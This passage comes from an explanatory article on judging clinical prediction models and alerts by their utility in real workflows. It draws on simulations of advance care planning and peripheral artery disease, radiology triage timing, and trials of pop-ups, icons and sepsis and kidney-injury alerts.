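| Combined limits | Outpatient follow-up reaches half of missed patients | 76% |
| Combined limits | Outpatient follow-up reaches all missed patients | 90.5% |

With the limits combined, 10% of patients refuse, staff can see three patients a day, and planning takes two days on average. Outpatient follow-up can reach patients who went home before planning was complete or whom staff had no time to see, but not those who refused.

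Discharge matters because 57% of stays last three days or less, and staff may need several days to bring the family together. In the simulation, the chance of finishing in time is

1 − e^(−length of stay / average time needed)

If planning takes two days on average, staff have a 39% chance of finishing during a one-day stay and a 78% chance during a three-day stay.

The simulation probably understates the effect of limited capacity. The daily cap applies only to true positives, so unnecessary conversations never count toward it. In practice, staff do not know in advance which flagged patients are appropriate. If 60% are, three conversations a day would reach fewer than two appropriate patients on average.

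The refusal result also looks slightly too high. If refusals remove 30% of the gain from true positives and the loss from false positives stays the same, at most 70% of the net gain can remain. Random sampling or the smoothing of the results may explain the difference.

At every starting capacity, outpatient follow-up that reached half of the missed patients added more utility than being able to hold one more inpatient conversation a day. Jung and colleagues did not include the cost of setting up either option, and they assumed that a conversation after discharge is worth as much as one in hospital.

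### Spending as a stand-in for patient benefit

Advance care planning is meant to match care to the patient's wishes, and lower spending does not show that it has done so. If a patient asks for every available treatment and gets it, the conversation has succeeded, but it counts as a loss in the score. If a patient dies a week after discharge, the score is good because spending is low.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that spending does not capture the true goal. They used it because a trial had measured it, and they consider it a rough guide to the direction of the effect. They present results as shares of the best case so that the conclusions do not depend on dollar values, but the shares still depend on the ratio of B to C. If the conversation were worth twice as much to an appropriate patient as the money it saves, the threshold would fall from 28% to 16%, and the shares would change.

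Jung and colleagues also raised and lowered each utility by 10% in every combination. The highest average utility ranged from −$15,800 to −$19,300 per patient, but the implied threshold ranged from 4% to 76%, because the four utilities are large compared with the differences between them. An evaluator should therefore test a range of values for B and C directly.

### Counting unused true positives as false negatives

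When the simulated staff reached their daily limit, Jung and colleagues counted any further true positives as false negatives. Handler and colleagues object that this makes precision and recall misleadingly low. Suppose a model flags six patients in a day, five of them correctly, and misses nobody, but staff have time for only three of the five.

| | Original predictions | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
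| True positives | 5 | 3 |
| False positives | 1 | 1 |
| False negatives | 0 | 2 |
| Precision | 83% | 75% |
| Recall | 100% | 60% |

The model's predictions are the same in both columns. If it correctly flagged a sixth appropriate patient, relabelled recall would fall to 50%.

Handler and colleagues accept that relabelling helps with choosing a cutoff. It also gives the correct total utility if an unused true positive has the same value as a false negative. The dollar figures meet this condition, since an appropriate patient who does not have the conversation costs $37,085 whether or not the model flagged them. Jung and colleagues report the simulation results as utility, so the objection does not undermine their findings. On the ward, relabelling would give the wrong total, because an alert that nobody has time for still carries an interruption penalty of 0.05.

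The utility-based matrix assigns no benefit to a prediction that staff cannot act on, so it counts no missed benefit, and u-recall for the day would be 100%. This avoids penalizing the model for limited staff capacity, but it leaves out the two patients who went without the conversation. An evaluator can report the model's recall, here 100%, alongside the share of correct predictions that staff acted on, here 60%. The hospital can then see that it needs more staff time and that a more sensitive model would not help.

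### When the provider is available

The choice of working days can matter as much as the number of patients staff can see. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) simulates a provider who tries to prevent surgical patients from returning to hospital through the emergency department. The data covered 19,331 admissions to a Los Angeles hospital, 969 of which were followed by such a readmission within 30 days. On each working day, the provider sees the eight available patients with the highest predicted risk.

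The last three columns show how many of the patients the provider saw were later readmitted.

| Model | AUROC | When a prediction is available | Monday only | Monday and Wednesday | Monday to Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with laboratory results | 0.854 | One day after surgery | 258 | 423 | 672 |
| Regression without laboratory results | 0.728 | After surgery | 155 | 263 | 502 |
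| LACE score | 0.737 | Day of discharge | 91 | 178 | 456 |
| HOSPITAL score | 0.717 | Day of discharge | 86 | 173 | 437 |

LACE has a slightly higher AUROC than the regression without laboratory results, and their net benefits at a 10% threshold are almost the same. But a provider who works only on Mondays reaches far fewer of the right patients with LACE than with the regression, because a patient who goes home on Tuesday has no LACE score on Monday, when the provider could have helped. The gap narrows when the provider works every weekday.

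The best schedule depends on how often a visit prevents a readmission. Mišić and colleagues assume that a visit prevents readmission for 10% of the patients who would otherwise return. Under that assumption, working five days a week with the best model gives the highest net saving, $523,850 over the 847 days simulated. At 5%, their costs would give a net saving of about $35,000 for five days a week and $162,000 for two.

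### One model as a nurse's list or a doctor's alert

In 2023, Michael Wornow and colleagues published APLUS, a software library for building simulations of this kind. According to the project's website, APLUS ML, the library is meant to show whether a model's benefits in a given workflow outweigh the costs, and by how much. The evaluator defines the states a patient can pass through, the rules for moving between them and the utility of each final state.

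APLUS ML's *Tutorial (PAD)* applies the library to peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that reduces blood flow to the limbs. Doctors often miss the disease because about half of patients have no symptoms. The risk scores come from three models, with AUROCs of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.81, that Ghanzouri, Amal and colleagues describe in *Performance and usability testing of an automated tool* (2022). The simulation draws patients from a set of 4,452 and runs for 500 days, averaging 35 visits a day.

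The tutorial compares two ways to deliver the scores:

- Nurse's list: a central team reviews the day's scores and follows up with as many as k patients. The team either takes the k highest scores or chooses at random among patients above a cutoff.
- Doctor's alert: a message appears in the record during the visit if the score reaches the cutoff. The doctor reads it with probability p.

Both lead to an ankle-brachial index test, which compares blood pressure in the ankle and arm. A low result suggests disease. In the example settings, a patient with an alert passes through these states:

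1. The doctor reads the alert with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise the patient remains untreated.
2. A doctor who has read the alert orders the test 95% of the time.
3. If the result is between 0.8 and 0.9, the doctor prescribes medication. If it is lower, the doctor refers the patient to a specialist. If it is higher, the patient remains untreated.
4. Of the patients referred, 80% try to book an appointment. The specialist sees two patients a day on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and patients give up after 30 days.
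5. The specialist prescribes medication, recommends surgery or finds that the patient does not have the disease.

Each patient ends up untreated, on medication or having surgery. The utilities, which are based on published estimates and clinicians' advice, multiply the patient's remaining years of life.

| | Untreated | Medication | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Moderate disease | 0.85 | 0.90 | Not applicable |
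| Severe disease | 0.60 | Not applicable | 0.68 |

The three baselines are "treat none", which gives every patient a risk score of 0, "treat all", which gives every patient a score of 1, and "optimistic", which removes the limits on staff. Each workflow's result is its gain over treating none, as a percentage of the gain in the optimistic case.

If specialists have unlimited time, the percentage of the possible gain that the alert achieves equals the percentage of alerts that doctors read. APLUS ML cites studies in which clinicians overrode up to 96% of alerts. If doctors read only the other 4%, the hospital would get 4% of the possible gain from any of the three models.

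When specialists' time is limited, persuading doctors to read more alerts may achieve little. The simulated clinic has about 245 visits and six specialist appointments a week. If more than about 2.4% of visits lead to an appointment request, reading more alerts mainly lengthens the wait, although doctors can still prescribe medication to some patients themselves.

The list's advantage over the alert comes from ranking, which lets nurses use their limited tests on the patients most likely to have the disease. If nurses chose at random, the list would do no better than the alert. Suppose nurses can test five patients a day and doctors read half of their alerts. When ten patients are above the cutoff, each has about a 50% chance of a test under either system. When 20 are above it, the nurses would reach only a quarter of them, while the doctors would still reach half.

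Which patients get specialist appointments also matters. In the example settings, a patient with a test result between 0.45 and 0.55 has a utility of 0.60 if untreated and 0.90 on medication. This gain of 0.30 is six times the gain for a patient with moderate disease. But the alert workflow assigns appointments in random order, so the patients with the most to gain may have to wait.

The utility table also subtracts nothing for the steps before the final state. A patient without the disease who gets an alert and has a normal test ends with a utility of 1.00, the same as a patient who never had either. With few limits on staff, the simulation will therefore tend to favour a low cutoff and a lot of testing. An evaluator could correct this by subtracting a small amount of utility for each alert and test. The simulation assumes that doctors ignore alerts at random, which may cause the opposite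 error if they respond more often to true alerts.

Stanford Health Care uses APLUS in the assessments it requires for every proposed AI system. In *Standing on FURM ground*, Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) describe the first six assessments, after which two systems moved on to planning and implementation. They choose a measure of utility to suit each use, suggesting, for example, days in hospital for a readmission model and waiting time for a model that screens emergency patients for heart attacks. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a 2026 study protocol, describes a plan to use APLUS to estimate a model's value before significant resources are committed to it.

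### Moving a scan up the queue

Some outputs only change the order in which staff do their existing work. In radiology triage, moving a suspicious scan to the front of the queue makes other patients wait longer.

Suppose a radiologist has three ordinary scans to read, which take six minutes each, followed by a scan showing a blood clot in the lungs, which takes 12 minutes. Moving the last scan to the front saves that patient 18 minutes but delays each of the others by 12, or 36 minutes in total. The change is worthwhile only if a minute's delay does more than twice as much harm to the patient with the clot as to each of the others.

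Reordering also gives a false negative a negative utility, even if radiologists read the scan as carefully as before. If the software misses a clot, other scans move ahead of that patient's scan, and the patient waits longer than under usual care. A false positive moves a scan without a clot ahead of others, which delays those patients, including any who have clots.

In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) studied 11,252 scans for suspected lung clots at one academic hospital, taken before and after the hospital introduced triage software. They compared the time from scan to first report with predictions from QuCAD, a queueing simulation. The table covers only scans that showed a clot.

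| | Average before | Average after | Observed saving (95% confidence interval) | Predicted saving (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes (5.85 to 38.6) | 29.6 minutes (23.2 to 38.1) |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 minutes (1.76 to 2.58) |

The software saved more time when radiologists were busier, because moving a scan to the front of the queue saves little time when few scans are waiting. A new exam of any kind arrived every 2.17 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.19 minutes at other times. A typical exam took about six minutes to read, so three radiologists would be busy about 95% of the time during working hours and 65% at other times.

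In the simulation, adding a fourth radiologist during working hours reduced the saving almost to zero. The software was just as sensitive as before, but the hospital had less need for it. The saving was zero if the software flagged every scan, because the order in which scans were read then did not change.

The close match between prediction and observation is weaker evidence than it seems. Thompson and colleagues assumed three radiologists, but the department typically had three or four on site, and with four the prediction for working hours would have been much too low. The observed savings also have wide confidence intervals. The researchers excluded 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because the recorded report time was earlier than the end of the scan. The study compared two periods, so other changes at the hospital could have affected the results.

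The study did not measure how long other patients waited, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The software would flag about five in every 1,000 exams. If each flagged exam moved forward by 30 minutes and took twice as long to read as a typical exam, the others would wait about 18 seconds longer on average. That seems a short delay to accept for earlier diagnosis of a dangerous clot, but it would grow if hospitals used software to prioritise many other conditions.

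Differences in workload may help explain why results differ in other studies. Thompson and colleagues cite two studies of clots that radiologists found in scans done for other reasons. In one, triage cut the median time to a report from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148, while the other found no significant change.

The utility of the minutes saved also depends on what happens after the report. Thompson and colleagues assume that triage does not change how long the later steps take. But if the patient then has to wait for a bed or for the team that starts treatment, a report that arrives 22 minutes sooner may not lead to earlier treatment.

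## Trials and deployments of displays, alerts and worklists

The response probabilities in the ward examples are invented. Real ones have to come from hospitals that have shown model outputs to staff. To measure the effect of the delivery channel alone, researchers must send the same message about similar patients to similar staff through different channels. If a hospital that sends alerts from a good model has fewer deaths than one that displays scores from a weaker model, the difference could be due to the model, the channel or the staff. Most trials compare a package of model, channel, training and response with usual care. They can show that the package helps, but not whether the same model would help through another channel.

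### One question, three channels

*Randomized Comparison of Electronic Health Record Alert Types in Eliciting Responses* reports a trial that comes close to isolating the channel, although it used no prediction model. Fixed rules picked out outpatients who might have advanced or recurrent gynaecological cancer. The software then asked the clinician whether they would be surprised if the patient died within six months. A "no" meant a poor prognosis, and the message recommended a conversation about the patient's goals of care. The last digit of the patient's record number determined which version appeared:

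- Pop-up on opening: a window that the clinician had to answer before using the record.
- Required on closing: a question on the charting screen that the clinician had to answer before closing the record.
- Optional banner: a small yellow strip at the side of the screen, which showed the question only if the clinician clicked on it.

Clinicians could put off the two required versions, which came back later. The last row of the table is calculated from the trial's counts.

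| | Pop-up on opening | Required on closing | Optional banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 521 | 677 | 588 |
| Encounters with a yes or no answer | 94.8% | 90.1% | 19.7% |
| Encounters in which the clinician first put off the question | 31.7% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| "No" as a share of yes and no answers | 10.3% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| "No" answers per 100 encounters | 10.2 | 6.4 | 2.7 |

Clinicians answered the pop-up almost five times as often as the banner, but the pop-up produced only 3.7 times as many "no" answers, the ones that can lead to a conversation. Clinicians may have been more likely to answer the banner for patients with a poor prognosis. If the share of "no" answers to the pop-up, 10.3%, is the true share of such patients, clinicians answered the banner with a probability of about 0.26 for them and 0.19 for the rest. This difference could be due to chance, since the share of "no"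 answers did not differ significantly between the pop-up and the banner.

The timing also seems to have changed the answers. Clinicians said "no" less often when closing the record than when opening it. The researchers suggest that clinicians were less willing to flag a patient who might already have left the clinic. The response rate alone would not show this difference.

The pop-up appeared 757 times and produced 53 "no" answers, or about 14 interruptions for each. Suppose that a "no" is worth 1 and an interruption costs 0.05, as on the ward. The values per encounter are

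pop-up: (53 − 757 × 0.05) / 521 = 0.029

banner: 16 / 588 = 0.027

The two are almost equal, and the banner would be better if the burden of an interruption were more than about 0.051. The question on closing appeared 873 times for 43 "no" answers, so it would match the pop-up only if the burden of each appearance were about 0.027, roughly half as much. Its burden could be that low because it comes at the end of the task, but the trial did not measure the burden of any version. The researchers planned to report conversations, referrals and survival separately, so the value of a "no" is also unknown. They randomised patients rather than clinicians, and a clinician used to answering the pop-up may have treated the banner differently from one who had only seen banners.

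### Pop-ups and icons compared with usual care

The 2025 trial by Walsh and colleagues compared a pop-up with an icon for flagging patients at risk of suicide in neurology clinics. The same prediction model selected patients in both groups, using a cutoff of a 2% predicted risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. Clinicians decided to assess patients much more often with the pop-up than with the icon, but the difference was smaller when counting only documented assessments.

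| | Pop-up and icon | Icon alone | Same clinics, one year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with high-risk patients | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician decided to assess | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | Not applicable |
| Assessment documented | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

Just over half of the decisions in the pop-up group led to a documented assessment, compared with 11 of 12 in the icon group. Some clinicians may have assessed patients without documenting it. But an evaluator who used clicks to estimate the response probability for the pop-up would get 0.42, while the records support only 0.22.

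Utility is measured against usual care, so the last column also matters. The rate of documented assessments was 14 percentage points higher with the pop-up than in the year before, and four points lower with the icon. The icon therefore shows no gain over usual care on this measure, although this comparison is not randomised.

The trial cannot show the value of an assessment because the records contained no suicide attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group in the 30 days after the encounters. The average predicted risk was about 3.4%, which implies about 20 attempts after 596 encounters. Either the records missed attempts or the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics, in which case nearly every alert would be a false positive.

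*Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* compared treatment of sinusitis while a rule-based alert ran silently with treatment after the alert began interrupting clinicians on screen. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Supportive care hardly changed (66% before and 71% after), so a general improvement in treatment is a less likely explanation for the rise.

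Clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the alert. At seven seconds each, the 3,037 alerts took about six hours, not counting the effort of returning to the interrupted task.

### Four tools built on one model

City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, uses one model to drive four tools, described by Roberts, Rossi and Zachariah in *Design, EHR Integration and Evaluation of Clinical Decision Support Workflows*. The model estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days and updates the estimate when new laboratory results arrive. All four tools encourage staff to discuss what care the patient wants or record it in an advance directive.

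| Tool | Who receives it | Channel | Patients by February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance directive alert | Clinical social workers | Pop-up on opening the record | 675 in 12 months |
| Goals-of-care alert | Clinicians on the inpatient team | Pop-up, first on opening the record and later on signing orders | 412 in 11 months |
| Goals-of-care flag | Hospital and clinic teams | Icon in schedules and patient lists | 431 in 4 months |
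| Intensive care consultations | Clinicians transferring a patient to intensive care | Consultation orders selected in advance | 8 in 1 month |

The tools have different users, patients and cutoffs, so their results cannot show which channel works best. The advance directive alert shows how delivery changes the accuracy staff experience. It appeared only if a social worker opened the patient's record, and social workers did not have time to open every record.

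| | All patients flagged by the model | Patients for whom the alert appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 798 | 484 |
| Precision | 37.8% | 44.1% |
| Recall | 48.8% | 34.1% |
| Median lead time | 36 days | 29 days |

These figures imply that the alert appeared for about 71% of the true positives (213 of 302) and 55% of the false positives (271 of 496). Social workers give priority to the sickest patients, so their own judgement made the alerts more precise. It probably also made the alerts less informative, because many concerned patients they had already chosen to see. A message may have added most for the roughly 88 true positives whose records stayed closed.

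A worklist could reach those patients, but only if staff had time to use it. Of 23 social workers who answered a survey, ten said a regular list of high-risk patients would help but they could not consistently act on it. Only four felt they received too many advance directive alerts.

The hospital chose the cutoff for 50% precision, based on a silent run in 2020, but precision in use was only 38%. The AUROC hardly changed, but the share of patients who died within 90 days fell from 15% to 9.8%. Roberts and colleagues attribute most of this to changes in the hospital's patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. An evaluator who used the precision from the silent run would have overestimated the benefit of each alert.

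Recorded responses in the deployment could also mislead. Clinicians often accepted a consultation order from the goals-of-care alert but closed the record without signing the order, so the consultation never happened. The team moved the alert to the moment when clinicians sign orders, and the number of signed orders rose modestly.

Social workers often responded to the advance directive alert by saying they were not assigned to the patient, which silenced it for seven days. Many gave this answer only to get past the alert, which appeared before they could read the record. The team added an option to review the record first, which silenced the alert for three hours. Taken at face value, the original answers would have suggested that the alerts were going to the wrong people.

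### A coloured score on the patient list

The CONCERN trial provides the strongest evidence here that a passive display can help patients. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems to show the CONCERN score or continue with usual care (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025).

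CONCERN predicts deterioration within 24 hours, mainly from how nurses monitor and document their patients. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who checks vital signs every two hours when the unit requires a check only every six. Another nurse may withhold a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is unusually low. Both actions suggest concern that others on the team might not notice.

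The score appeared as a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name on the patient list, the first screen that nurses, doctors and other prescribers saw after logging in. The icon updated every hour, and staff did not have to acknowledge it. Double-clicking the icon showed the reasons for the score, a trend over up to 72 hours and a comparison with other patients.

A display in such a prominent place can have a substantial effect even if each glance rarely leads to action. If the chance of a response is r each time someone sees the icon, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one response after n views is

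1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 0.05, 20 views give a 64% chance of at least one response. The views would not be fully independent, because a clinician who ignores a red icon once may have a reason to ignore it again. An evaluator should still measure the response to a display over a whole shift rather than per view.

| | CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital encounters | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
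| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93) |

The headline result, a 35.6% lower risk of death, comes from the first ratio. NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality rates of 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

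The increase in transfers is the clearest sign that staff acted differently. Rossetti and colleagues argue that moving patients to intensive care earlier gave clinicians time to prevent deaths. The hospitals kept their existing rules for responding to deterioration, so a red icon required no particular action. None of the trial's outcomes measured how often staff looked at the icon, visited a patient sooner or started treatment earlier. Staff were also trained with presentations, pocket cards and posters, and the trial cannot separate the effect of this training from that of the display.

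The way the trial counted deaths may explain part of the difference between the groups. The analysis followed each patient only until the first event, so someone who moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. CONCERN led to more transfers, which could have removed some deaths from its count. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than expected in the CONCERN group. This could explain the whole difference in deaths only if nearly all the extra transferred patients died, which is unlikely.

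Patients also moved between units in different groups. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift in which it occurred, so if a patient spent days on a CONCERN unit and then died in a usual-care unit, the death could count toward the usual-care group. That group included 12 intensive care units, compared with nine in the CONCERN group. The analysis adjusted for time in intensive care, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

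The result may not carry over to hospitals where nurses document differently. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, notes that charting habits vary even between nurses on the same unit. A nurse on a busy shift may take a patient's vital signs on time but enter them late. Nurses could also change their charting once they know it affects the score. The researchers checked the model's performance partway through the study and decided it did not need updating.

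For a utility function, the CONCERN trial provides an estimate of the total effect of using the score, but not the value of each clinician response to it. The adjusted results amount to roughly three fewer deaths and three more intensive care transfers per 1,000 encounters. No unit received the same score as an alert, so the trial cannot show whether an alert would have saved more or fewer lives.

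### Accurate alerts that did not help

An alert can be almost perfectly accurate and still have no measurable benefit. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up for a sudden loss of kidney function at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The alert fired when a patient's creatinine, a waste product in the blood, had risen enough to meet the definition of the condition. Laboratory errors caused false positives in only 11 of the 6,030 patients, so the alert's precision was 99.8%.

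The software randomised each patient to a visible alert or a silent one that staff never saw. Both groups had the same detection rule, so the trial isolates the effect of showing the alert.

| | Visible alert | Silent alert |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous intravenous fluids ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Kidney injury recorded in the patient's problem list | 70.0% | 63.0% |
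| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |

Staff noticed the alerts, but most patients' care did not change. The confidence interval for the last row runs from 1.4 fewer bad outcomes per 100 patients to 2.7 more, so the trial rules out a large average benefit. The trial also shows why precision is a poor guide to utility here. Wilson and colleagues point out that acute kidney injury has no proven treatment that works for everyone, and the alert did not recommend specific changes for each patient. If the available actions barely help, B is close to zero, and even a perfectly accurate alert cannot make up for the interruption.

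The results differed between teaching and non-teaching hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died within 14 days (59 deaths), compared with 8.6% in the silent group (33 deaths). At the four teaching hospitals, the alert group had slightly fewer deaths, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare individual hospitals but grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the data, and they regard the finding as a hypothesis to test.

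The investigators could not explain the extra deaths. Statistical analyses found no link between the deaths and intravenous fluids, drugs, kidney consultations or the number of other alerts. Alerts may have distracted staff from more important care, or made them feel they had to act. Setting the worst effect of an alert at a few seconds of lost time, as is usual, may therefore be too optimistic. A utility function should include a scenario in which responding to a correct alert does harm.

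Later studies have not settled whether alerts for acute kidney injury help patients. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 2,208 adults that added a bundle of recommended care to the alert. Clinicians diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but patients did no better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury and less use of anti-inflammatory drugs that can damage the kidneys, but not with lower mortality.

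### Sepsis alerts and the value of a prompt response

The kidney trial compared patients with and without a visible alert. A 2022 study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins, instead compared patients by whether clinicians responded promptly to their alerts. TREWS ran at five hospitals between April 2018 and September 2020. According to TechNewsLit, clinicians confirmed about 4,200 sepsis alerts within three hours and nearly 2,700 later.

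*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality after adjustment for other differences was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. If confirmation caused the whole difference, every 30 prompt confirmations would prevent about one death.

A utility function needs this kind of number for the benefit of a response, but the study cannot establish it because it did not randomise clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients whose alerts were confirmed late may have had a smaller or overstretched care team, which could have worsened their care with or without an alert. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, calls the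 study a trial, which suggests more certainty than the design allows.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes one hospital where usual care before TREWS already included an alert, a rule-based sepsis pop-up. For that hospital, the utility of switching to TREWS is the gain over the old pop-up. Comparing prompt and late confirmations does not measure that gain.

Response rates also vary too much between systems to use one system's rate for another. About 61% of the TREWS alerts for patients with sepsis got a response within three hours. At a health system cited in the 2026 commentary, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's sepsis alerts. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the second includes false alerts.

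*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a more recent sepsis trial that did randomise the alert. The trial, at one centre in Thailand, randomised groups of patients to a machine learning alert or standard care. About 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with 60% in the other group. By three hours, the gap had narrowed from 8.3 to 5.5 percentage points, so the alert partly brought forward treatment that patients would soon have had anyway.

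It is tempting to combine this result with the one from TREWS. If each patient treated earlier gained as much as TREWS patients seemed to gain from a prompt confirmation, the alert would reduce mortality by

0.083 × 0.033 = 0.0027

or about three deaths per 1,000 sepsis patients. The calculation is only illustrative, because receiving antibiotics within an hour is not the same as having an alert confirmed within three. But it shows why researchers often measure treatment times instead of deaths. With a mortality rate of about 17.6%, a trial would need roughly 300,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference.

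Only three of the 11 studies in the 2025 review examined what happened after hospitals used the alerts; the rest assessed only accuracy. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found eight eligible studies, most of them retrospective, and concluded that researchers still need to show a consistent benefit to patients.

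### Which values the studies can supply

An evaluator needs estimates of how often staff respond, how much harm an interruption causes and how much each response helps. None of these studies provides all three estimates.

| Study | Response | Interruption | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer prognosis question | Rates for three channels | Number of alerts, but not their cost | Not measured |
| Suicide-risk model | Decisions and documented assessments | Number of encounters with a pop-up | No events recorded |
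| Sinusitis antibiotics | Change in prescribing | Median of seven seconds per alert | Better prescribing, but no patient outcomes |
| City of Hope advance directive alert | Share of flagged records opened | Number of alerts and users' opinions | Not measured |
| CONCERN | Not measured, apart from later transfers | No forced interruption | Fewer deaths from the whole package |
| Kidney injury alert | Small changes in orders and documentation | Number of alerts, but not their cost | No average benefit |
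| TREWS | Prompt confirmation for patients with sepsis | Not measured | Association with lower mortality |
| Thai sepsis alert | More patients given antibiotics within an hour | Not measured | No estimate of deaths prevented |

A raw count of alerts can overstate how often clinicians were interrupted. The kidney trial recorded 226,316 alerts, or about 38 per patient, but this total includes silent alerts, which interrupted nobody. A visible alert stopped for 48 hours for any clinician who answered it, while silent alerts had no such limit, so visible alerts probably made up less than half of the total.

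Dividing a trial's total benefit by the number of responses can mislead too. Suppose an alert prevents two deaths among 1,000 patients and staff respond to 100 alerts. The average is 0.02 deaths prevented per response, but only if nobody benefited from an alert that staff dismissed but acted on later. The calculation would be meaningless in CONCERN, where staff did not have to click on anything.

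Publications on healthcare AI rarely report workflow or process measures, such as how often clinicians accept alerts, how long they take to act and how much work the system creates. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, examined 275 publications and found such measures in only 13 (4.7%). Another 249 described a real-world setting or deployment but had no verified measure of this kind.

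The 4.7% may be too low, because Xu and colleagues took much of their information from titles and abstracts and could have missed measures reported only in the full text. The total also includes 169 reviews, which may have had no workflow data of their own. Even if all 13 publications with such measures were primary studies, they would make up only 12% of the 106 primary studies.

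## Choosing the utility values and checking them

An evaluator usually has to combine values from several sources. Estimates of the same value can differ between sources by a factor of ten or more, and the choice between them can determine whether a model looks worth using.

### Setting the values

An evaluator can set the values in eight steps:

1. Name the decision and the person who makes it. On the ward, a nurse decides whether to examine a patient now or at the next round.
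2. Map the workflow by watching staff. Note who sees the output, on which device, and what they would have done without it.
3. Set usual care at zero, including any older warning score that staff already use.
4. Choose a unit. The ward's unit is the benefit of acting on one true case. Deaths, months of life or money also work if the evaluator can convert every benefit and cost to them.
5. Fill in a value for each outcome in each channel, even where the value seems to be zero.
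6. Agree on the values with clinicians and patients.
7. Vary each value and note where the decision changes.
8. Record the values, their ranges and the decision rule before anyone sees the model's results.

Questions about trade-offs help people agree on values. Suppose acting on one true case is worth 1. If a team would accept ten unnecessary work-ups to act on one true case, an unnecessary work-up has a utility of −0.1. If it would accept 20 interruptions, an interruption has a utility of −0.05. The evaluator should ask about work-ups and interruptions separately, because someone who says how many "false alarms" they would tolerate could mean either.

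*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing models on new data, recommends choosing the threshold before the utility analysis, in discussion with clinical experts and patient focus groups. Choosing early helps keep the team from adjusting its choices to get a better result. On the ward, lowering the interruption penalty from 0.05 to 0.03 would triple the alert's total from 1.5 to 4.5, and a team that had already seen the first total could easily persuade itself that 0.03 was reasonable.

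Some hospitals let staff choose a cutoff directly. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes showing the clinical team the number of alerts, the precision and the sensitivity at several cutoffs. This makes the workload clear, but the team's choice reflects its capacity and its hopes for the model as well as its values. In *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time*, the developers set workflow limits in advance, such as the expected number of alerts per shift and site. A hospital can combine these approaches by agreeing on values first and then using the expected number of alerts to check that staff can handle the workload.

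### When the sources disagree

Hospital patients can develop dangerous blood clots, and heparin injections reduce the risk but can cause bleeding. Guidelines recommend heparin for patients at high risk but don't define high risk. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to set that threshold, using records of 47,889 patients at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals and a survey of 214 doctors.

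| Source of the threshold | Risk of a clot | Patients at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision analysis, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 100% |
| Cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity | 0.9% | 35% |
| Decision analysis, including cost | 1.0% | 30% |
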